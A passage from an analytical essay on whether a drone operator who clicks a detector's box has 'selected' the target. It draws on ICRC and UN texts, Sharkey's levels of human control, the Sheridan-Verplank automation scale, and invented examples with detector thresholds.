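Sari's first objection is that verification doesn't divide, as the ICRC suggests, into technical tasks, which machines may perform, and judgements of lawfulness, which they may not. A weapon that compares sensor data with a stored profile at a set level of confidence is gathering information and assessing its reliability, and Article 57 requires both. This objection applies even when an operator clicks a box. Under the ICRC's distinction, drawing the box would seem to be a technical task and clicking it a legal judgement, but discarding the truck's detection at 0.47 was a judgement about reliability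 that no person made.

Sari's second objection is that the weapon hasn't found anything at activation, so there is no specific object to verify and the duty cannot be complete. His third is that the ICRC's position conflicts with its own commitments. In its paper, the ICRC rejects classifying objects as military in advance and wants attackers to keep gathering information during an attack, as far as feasible. If the attack starts at activation, that information has to be gathered afterwards, and when a weapon picks its own targets, only the machine can do this. Sari argues that the ICRC's position, taken to its conclusion, would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, which the ICRC doesn't claim.

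The second objection is stronger for trucks than for tanks. On a stretch of front where only enemy armour moves, a user might have good grounds to believe before launch that anything matching "tank" will be a lawful target. That judgement depends little on the individual tank. Limits on area and time are meant to create such conditions, and the ICRC could say that a user who respects them has verified every strike in advance as far as is feasible. Sari could answer that a damaged tank whose crew is surrendering would also match, and that only something present at the moment of attack could detect the surrender. On a supply road with civilian lorries, a user could hardly meet the ICRC's test with a "truck" category, and one who took the test seriously wouldn't launch.

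The disagreement also shaped the rolling text. The June draft required a responsible chain of command, "including ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human". This could mean that a human is responsible for the assessment but need not perform every part of it, or, in a reading Sari links to the ICRC, that no machine may ever perform it. Sari considers only the first reading tenable, because reserving every legal determination to people would leave no lawful way to use the weapons the text is meant to regulate.

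If some duties still have to be met after activation, he sees three ways to meet them. The system can hand control back to a person before it strikes, make the assessment itself, or break off whenever an attack would need a judgement beyond its abilities. He calls the first operationally self-defeating because it slows the attack. He thinks current technology isn't good enough for the second where civilians are at risk, and that the third would mean giving up many strikes.

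Ukrainian practice partly contradicts his last point, since Hornet crews usually have an operator confirm the target. Confirming is easy when one operator flies one drone with a working connection, harder when the operator has several drones in the air, and impossible under jamming.

If a drone loses its link before anyone has picked a target, only the other two options remain. Its detector cannot identify whose truck it has found, so the drone would be guessing if it assessed the target on its own. Under Sari's third option, it would attack only categories such as tanks and artillery, in places where no civilians are nearby, and otherwise break off. A careful commander who followed the ICRC's limits on target types and areas would choose much the same settings before launch.

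## Does choosing from a filtered list count as selection?

The UN draft and the American directive both depend on who selects the target, but neither specifies how much choice counts as selecting. A scale of human control by the Sheffield roboticist Noel Sharkey comes closer to an answer because it distinguishes choosing among several targets that a program offers from approving a single one. *Staying in the loop* (Sharkey, 2016) recast the split between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons as levels of human supervision, partly to make it clearer who is responsible for an attack. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018), which he wrote for the Geneva talks as chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, set out five levels. The third column of the table adds the drone controls that come closest to each level.

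| Level | Who does what | Closest drone arrangement | Sharkey's verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A person thinks a target over before starting any attack | Free cursor alone | Ideal |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses among them | Boxes-only interface, several boxes | Could be acceptable |
| 3 | A program selects one target and a person must approve it | Boxes-only interface, one box | Unacceptable |
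| 4 | A program selects a target and a person has a short time to veto it | A drone that dives unless the operator stops it | Unacceptable |
| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks it by itself | Machine choice | Unacceptable |

Level 1 requires more than a free cursor. The person must also know the situation around the target at the time of the attack, notice changes, have time to think and be able to stop the attack quickly. An operator who points a cursor at a truck five seconds before impact probably meets few of these conditions.

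Sharkey accepts the list at level 2 only if the person deliberates about it. The operator has to ask whether an attack is necessary and appropriate, and whether the law permits attacking any of the suggested targets. An operator with too little time or too many distractions could fail to notice that a target is unlawful.

He also warns that a ranked list is especially risky, because people tend to accept whatever the computer puts at the top. Detector scores create such a ranking when the screen shows them. In the earlier example of three drones that each attack the highest-scoring tank or truck left in the field, the third hits the ambulance. An operator who habitually picks the top box would also hit the ambulance on the third attack. Hiding the scores would remove the ranking, but it would also remove the operator's only sign of how well each object matched its label.

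Sharkey's objection to level 3 comes from psychology. He separates slow, deliberate reasoning from the fast, automatic kind that people fall back on under pressure. When people reason automatically, they suppress doubt, invent causes, accept suggestions and ignore missing evidence. Someone watching men load muckrakes onto a truck might see fighters loading rifles. Sharkey cites an experiment by Cummings in which operators supervised Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendations were wrong, operators who only had to approve them became significantly less accurate. For level 4, he points to the Patriot batteries that shot down a British and an American aircraft during the Iraq war, killing three people.

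### The 1978 scale

Sharkey adapted his levels from research on how people supervise machines. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) presented an early and influential scale of this kind in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, an MIT report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* explains that they proposed the levels because many people at the time thought of a system as either automated or not.

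Most later publications use a condensed, ten-level version of the scale, which *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) reproduces. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 2 the computer offers a complete set of options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it. Levels 7 to 10 differ in how much the computer tells the person afterwards, and at level 10 it ignores the person.

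The older scale puts choosing from a complete set of options and choosing from a narrowed set at different levels, while Sharkey puts both at his level 2. The difference matters for a boxes-only interface, which offers a complete set only when the detector has boxed every relevant object. In the earlier example of three vehicles, each with a 70% chance of being boxed, that happens only about a third of the time. Otherwise the operator has a narrowed set or no options at all, and can't tell from the screen that anything is missing.

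The original table was more detailed than the condensed list and broke each level into functions, such as getting the options, selecting an action, approving it and starting it. On a boxes-only drone, the detector gets the options, the operator selects one and the drone starts the action. Johnson and colleagues question whether getting the options is a lesser role than selecting one. If whoever gets the options can filter them, and the other party has no other way to learn what they were, it is unclear who holds the power. They raise this as a reason to distrust any single scale of autonomy, and they leave the question open.

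They add that the 1978 table described levels for "a single elemental decisive step", and that later researchers extended it to whole activities. Almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if the task is small enough. If a Bumblebee's controls work as reports describe, it is fully autonomous at drawing squares around vehicles but has no autonomy in designating one. Whether the drone or the pilot selected the truck therefore depends partly on how finely one divides the attack into tasks.

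Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected, and *Modeling Human–System Interaction* notes that the levels in the 1978 report were never meant as guidance for designers. They are still widely used to judge human control over AI, according to *Human control of AI systems*. It seems fair to use them, and the levels Sharkey derived from them, to describe a drone's controls, but they cannot by themselves establish that level 2 is good enough.

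### Three views of the click

On the selection view, an operator who clicks a box has selected the target, because the click determines which object is targeted and the operator could have declined. The US Department of Defense holds this view most clearly. Its directive defines autonomous weapons by whether they can select and engage targets without a person, and Amoroso and Tamburrini note in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021) that the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch do the same. A drone that waits for a click isn't autonomous under any of these definitions. Sari agrees that the operator has made the selection as long as people make all the selection decisions.

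The philosopher Robert Sparrow, whom Amoroso and Tamburrini quote, separates identifying possible targets from choosing which of them to attack. He defines an autonomous weapon as one that can do both without human oversight. A boxes-only drone identifies possible targets but leaves the choice to the operator, so it also falls outside his definition.

These definitions sort weapons into categories, and classifying a drone as non-autonomous doesn't show that its operator has done enough. The Red Cross clearly doesn't think a click is always enough.

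On the ratification view, the click only confirms a result the software has already reached, because the filter did the discriminating. The organisation Article 36 comes closest to this view. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, cite its example of a person who simply presses a "fire" button in response to a computer's indications. The example doesn't mention a choice among several boxes, so applying it to that case is a further step. The best argument for that step is the question Johnson and colleagues ask about filtered options.

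One way to test the claim that the filter did the discriminating is to count the objects that the detector and the operator each rule out. The invented frame has eleven objects, and a single drone can strike only one, which leaves ten to rule out. At a threshold of 0.50, the detector rules out five and the operator rules out the other five. At 0.75, the detector rules out nine and the operator one. At 0.35, the detector rules out only the generator, and the operator rules out the other nine. So the ratification view looks right at a high threshold and wrong at a low one, even though the drone and the field haven't changed.

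A weakness of this count is that it depends on which objects a person listed, in this case eleven. If it started instead from a detector's raw predictions, around 1,000 per image, the detector would discard nearly all of them at any threshold, and the operator would do almost none of the selecting. Counting only the objects that somebody might plausibly attack is fairer, because most raw predictions cover grass or duplicate other boxes, and an unaided person would also ignore the grass. People can still disagree about which objects to include.

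On the conditional view, the answer depends on whether the operator has a free cursor, has a real option to decline, knows what the detector cannot show, and has time. Sharkey holds a version of this view, since he accepts a list only if the operator deliberates. Amoroso and Tamburrini hold another. Their default for all weapons is the two highest levels of control, which include choosing from a list. They allow lower levels only as exceptions that states have agreed on for specific weapons and uses.

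Neither version contains exactly these four conditions. Time and the ability to stop an attack come from Sharkey. Knowledge of the detector's limits comes from Amoroso and Tamburrini, who want training to cover the known and likely failures of autonomous functions. Nobody in this debate seems to demand a free cursor outright. The closest is a footnote in which Amoroso and Tamburrini cite Hew's distinction between sensors that infer what objects are present and devices that extend a person's own sight. They recommend that weapons carry both. A detector is the first kind and plain video is the second, and a free cursor lets the operator act on what the video shows.

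Their conditions may be stricter than they first appear. They also want the system to present its information in terms people can understand and to explain why it suggests a target, and they concede that deep neural networks mostly cannot do this. They call weapons that fail these requirements "incompatible with the proper exercise" of meaningful human control. A box marked "truck, 0.84" shows the operator the network's label and confidence score, but not the reasons for them. Read literally, the requirement would rule out every detector on the drones discussed here, even when the operator has ten boxes to choose from and a minute to think. A looser reading, in which a label, a score and a clear picture are enough, fits better with their choice to make the list part of the default.

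### The choice as a formula

The three views are easier to compare with the choice written out. Let $A$ be the set of objects present. The detector passes on a subset $F(A)$, the candidate set. Let $u(x)$ be the value of attacking object $x$, counting military gain, civilian harm and the law together. Attacking nothing, written 0, has value zero, and every protected object has a negative value. An operator with a boxes-only interface and a single drone picks

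$$c(A) = \arg\max_{x \,\in\, F(A)\,\cup\,\{0\}} u(x)$$

which means the best boxed object, or nothing if every box is worse than nothing. The cost of the filter is the gap between the best choice overall and the best choice on the list:

$$\ell(A) = \max_{x \,\in\, A\,\cup\,\{0\}} u(x) \;-\; \max_{x \,\in\, F(A)\,\cup\,\{0\}} u(x)$$

This gap is never negative, because everything on the list was also in the field. The filter could therefore hurt, but never help, an operator who judged every object correctly. Real operators see a small picture and a label, and act on an estimate of $u(x)$ that may be badly wrong. A filter can help them by removing objects they would have misjudged, as the strict list did for people naming photographs.

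The four conditions change different parts of the formula. A free cursor expands the set to include unboxed objects that the operator has noticed. A real option to decline keeps the 0 in the formula. Time and knowing that "truck" includes ambulances both improve the estimates of $u(x)$. Knowing what the detector misses gives the operator some idea of how large $\ell(A)$ might be.

### A single box

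Suppose $F(A)$ contains only a military truck. Sharkey's level 2 then becomes level 3, because the program has proposed one target and the operator can only approve it or not. An interface can move from a level he might accept to one he rejects between two video frames, without any change to the drone. If three vehicles are in view and each has an independent 70% chance of getting a box, the operator sees exactly one box about 19% of the time.

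Whether the click counts as selection should depend on why only one vehicle has a box. If the truck is alone on the road, $A$ also has one member, and a pilot with a free cursor and no detector would face the same choice. It would be odd to deny that this pilot had selected the truck. If two other vehicles stand nearby without boxes, the filter has determined which vehicle the drone can hit, and the ratification view describes the click well. The screen shows one box in both cases, so an operator can tell them apart only by searching the rest of the picture.

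Sharkey would presumably reject the click even in the case of the lone truck, because he worries that people trust what a computer suggests. That worry is a stronger objection when the box is wrong and the operator needs to decline it than when the box is right.

Amoroso and Tamburrini would instead allow approval of a single target in deliberate targeting, where people have already chosen a known objective and the operator only confirms that nothing has changed. They would also allow it in places such as deserts and the high seas, provided that civilians are absent. Launching a Hornet at a truck that reconnaissance has already found and identified might fit the first exception, but sending it along a road to look for targets would not. Amoroso and Tamburrini also treat long loitering and learned decision-making as reasons to demand more human control, and a hunting drone with a neural network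 has both.

### A better target without a box

Suppose $A$ contains a supply truck worth 3 and a rocket launcher under netting worth 10, and the detector boxes only the truck. With a boxes-only interface, the operator strikes the truck, so $\ell(A) = 10 - 3 = 7$.

A defender of the selection view would reply that the operator still selected the truck, just as someone who buys a loaf in a shop that has run out of rye has selected that loaf, not merely approved the shop's stock. This argument is correct but incomplete. The operator decided that this truck would be hit and should answer for that.

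But the operator's ranking of the two targets had no effect on the result. The strike would have been the same even if the launcher had been worth 100. The shopper can usually see that the rye shelf is empty and go elsewhere, while the operator may not know that the launcher is there. Sharkey uses Daniel Kahneman's phrase "What You See Is All There Is" for the habit of building a confident story from the evidence at hand. In his example, a man firing a rifle seems to be a hostile fighter until someone looks around and finds the wolf attacking his goats. The same habit would lead an operator to assume that the boxes mark every target present.

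Knowing the detector's weaknesses can change the decision even if the launcher never gets a box. Say that intelligence gives an even chance that a launcher is in the area, and the detector boxes netted launchers 30% of the time. When no launcher box appears, the chance that one is there anyway is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.7}{0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5} \approx 41\%$$

If the operator can give up the truck and fly closer to search, and would be sure to find and hit any launcher there, searching is worth about 0.41 × 10 = 4.1, more than the truck's 3. An operator who wrongly believes that the detector finds 95% of launchers would put the chance of a launcher at about 5% and take the truck. Both operators click or decline in the same interface, but only the one who knows the 30% figure is weighing the truck against what the filter may have hidden. Searching won't help if the detector has no category for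 the object, so an operator looking for a generator also needs a free cursor.

Part of this problem also arises in shopping, where people look at only a few of the products on sale. Economists who study choice under limited attention call those few products the consideration set. If a shopper buys tea without ever considering coffee, we can't tell from the purchase whether they prefer tea to coffee. Under the older theory of choice, we would conclude that they do, because coffee was available.

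The same caution applies to an investigator reviewing a strike. If an operator hit a truck beside houses when another stood in an open field, this doesn't show indifference to civilians if the detector drew no box around the second truck and the operator never noticed it. An army could find out more by replaying the footage to operators with a box drawn by hand around the second truck. If they now choose that truck, the missing box determined the earlier choice; otherwise, the operators' own judgement did.

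When an interface highlights detected objects and lets the operator move the cursor freely, the highlights change which targets the operator considers, but the operator can still select any target. An interface that allows only boxed objects to be selected also limits which targets are available, so an operator who spots a launcher without a box cannot select it. This is the best reason to make a free cursor one of the conditions, although the cursor helps only if the operator notices the launcher.

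Limited attention also makes the four conditions conflict. Considering an option takes time, which is one reason people consider only a few. An operator with five seconds has 2.5 seconds per box if there are two boxes, but half a second if there are ten. Lowering the threshold in the invented frame from 0.75 to 0.35 makes the list more complete but leaves the operator much less time to deliberate about each option. An operator whose drone is still cruising can have both a long list and time to think, so the conditional view is easiest to satisfy in that case.

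### A box around an ambulance

In the last case, $F(A)$ contains an ambulance that the detector has labelled "truck". If the operator recognises it, nothing changes. The ambulance has negative value, so declining is always better than choosing it, even if it is the only box on the screen.

That result depends entirely on the operator being able to decline. If the software dives the drone at the best available box when the operator does nothing, or if a commander punishes operators who bring a drone back, the 0 is in effect no longer in the set. The selection view assumes a real option to decline but includes no way to check for one. Strike records would give some indication. If a unit's operators approve 99% of their boxes, either the detector is excellent or the operators have stopped looking, and someone would have to examine the approved and declined boxes to find out which.

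The ambulance is a problem for the ratification view. If the click merely confirms the filter's result, the operator who strikes the ambulance can say that the software chose it, and the developer can say that a person approved it. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe this kind of gap for fully autonomous weapons, where everyone from programmers to commanders can plead a limited role. They want human control to stop a malfunction from causing an unlawful strike, make it possible to hold somebody responsible, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decision. Calling the click a ratification gives up on holding somebody responsible in the cases where that is most needed.

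The selection view has the opposite problem, because it would place all the blame on an operator who had four seconds, a blurred picture and no idea that the category "truck" included ambulances. Under the conditional view, operators are responsible for a strike if they had time, could decline and knew what the category included. If these conditions weren't met, more of the blame falls on the people who chose the interface, the category list and the training. This is a moral argument, and courts may divide responsibility differently, but it matches how people usually judge someone who acted on bad information from others.

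### Human spotters and commanders also filter

Even without a detector, a drone operator rarely chooses from every possible target. A reconnaissance crew reports some vehicles and overlooks others, and a commander assigns the operator one stretch of road. In a NATO operation, staff would have shortened the target list several times before the flight. If choosing from targets that other people have filtered counts as selection, choosing from a detector's boxes seems to count too.

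The literature on human control supports this point. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control*, observe that existing military practice already limits how much control people exert, and ask how far that practice should shape what we expect in future. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, Ekelhof (2018) describes the fear behind the debate as a fear that people will no longer decide matters of life and death, but few people in an army have ever decided such matters alone.

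The Dutch government has relied on a similar idea. Its "wider loop" approach places human control with the commanders who plan an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept this for objectives that planners know about in advance, but reject it for targets of opportunity, because the commander's judgement may be out of date by the time a loitering weapon finds something. So when a drone searches a road for targets, the commander's filter cannot replace a judgement about the particular truck it finds.

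How a human filter responds when questioned matters more. Suppose a reconnaissance crew reports two trucks and the operator asks whether there is anything else. The crew can answer that they left out a third truck because it has stopped beside some houses, and a generator because they didn't think it worth a drone. In one short exchange, the operator has heard the crew's reasons and widened the list. The crew made a judgement when they left out the third truck, and it may have been a good one.

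The detector's silence about the truck at 0.47 reflects no judgement about that truck. A developer picked 0.50 before the truck existed as a target. An operator with a threshold control could lower it, and the lists would grow in a fixed order:

$$F_{0.75}(A) \subset F_{0.50}(A) \subset F_{0.35}(A)$$

Turning the dial adds whatever next most resembles the training images, including the wounded soldier and the haystack, but no setting adds the generator. If asked for "anything that could power a radar", a person would mention the generator immediately.

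The advantage of human filters is easy to exaggerate. The four habits that Sharkey lists, such as suppressing doubt and ignoring absent evidence, affect spotters as much as operators. A spotter who mistook muckrakes for rifles will give confident reasons for the mistake, and may have invented them afterwards. An investigator can run a saved frame through the same software and get the same boxes, but cannot check a tired soldier's memory this way. When jamming has cut the radio, the operator cannot question the crew either.

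Still, an operator who can reach a spotter can correct an omission without first noticing the missing object. With a detector, the operator must see the launcher unaided and then have a free cursor to act on it. So the comparison supports counting the click as selection when the operator can look beyond the boxes or ask someone who has, but gives much less support when the boxes are the operator's only source of information.

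This difference comes from the limits of today's small onboard detectors and may not last. A model that could answer a plain-language question, for example by reporting that there is also a generator by the trees, would work more like the reconnaissance crew. Someone would have to test how often its answers were correct, and the operator would need time to ask.
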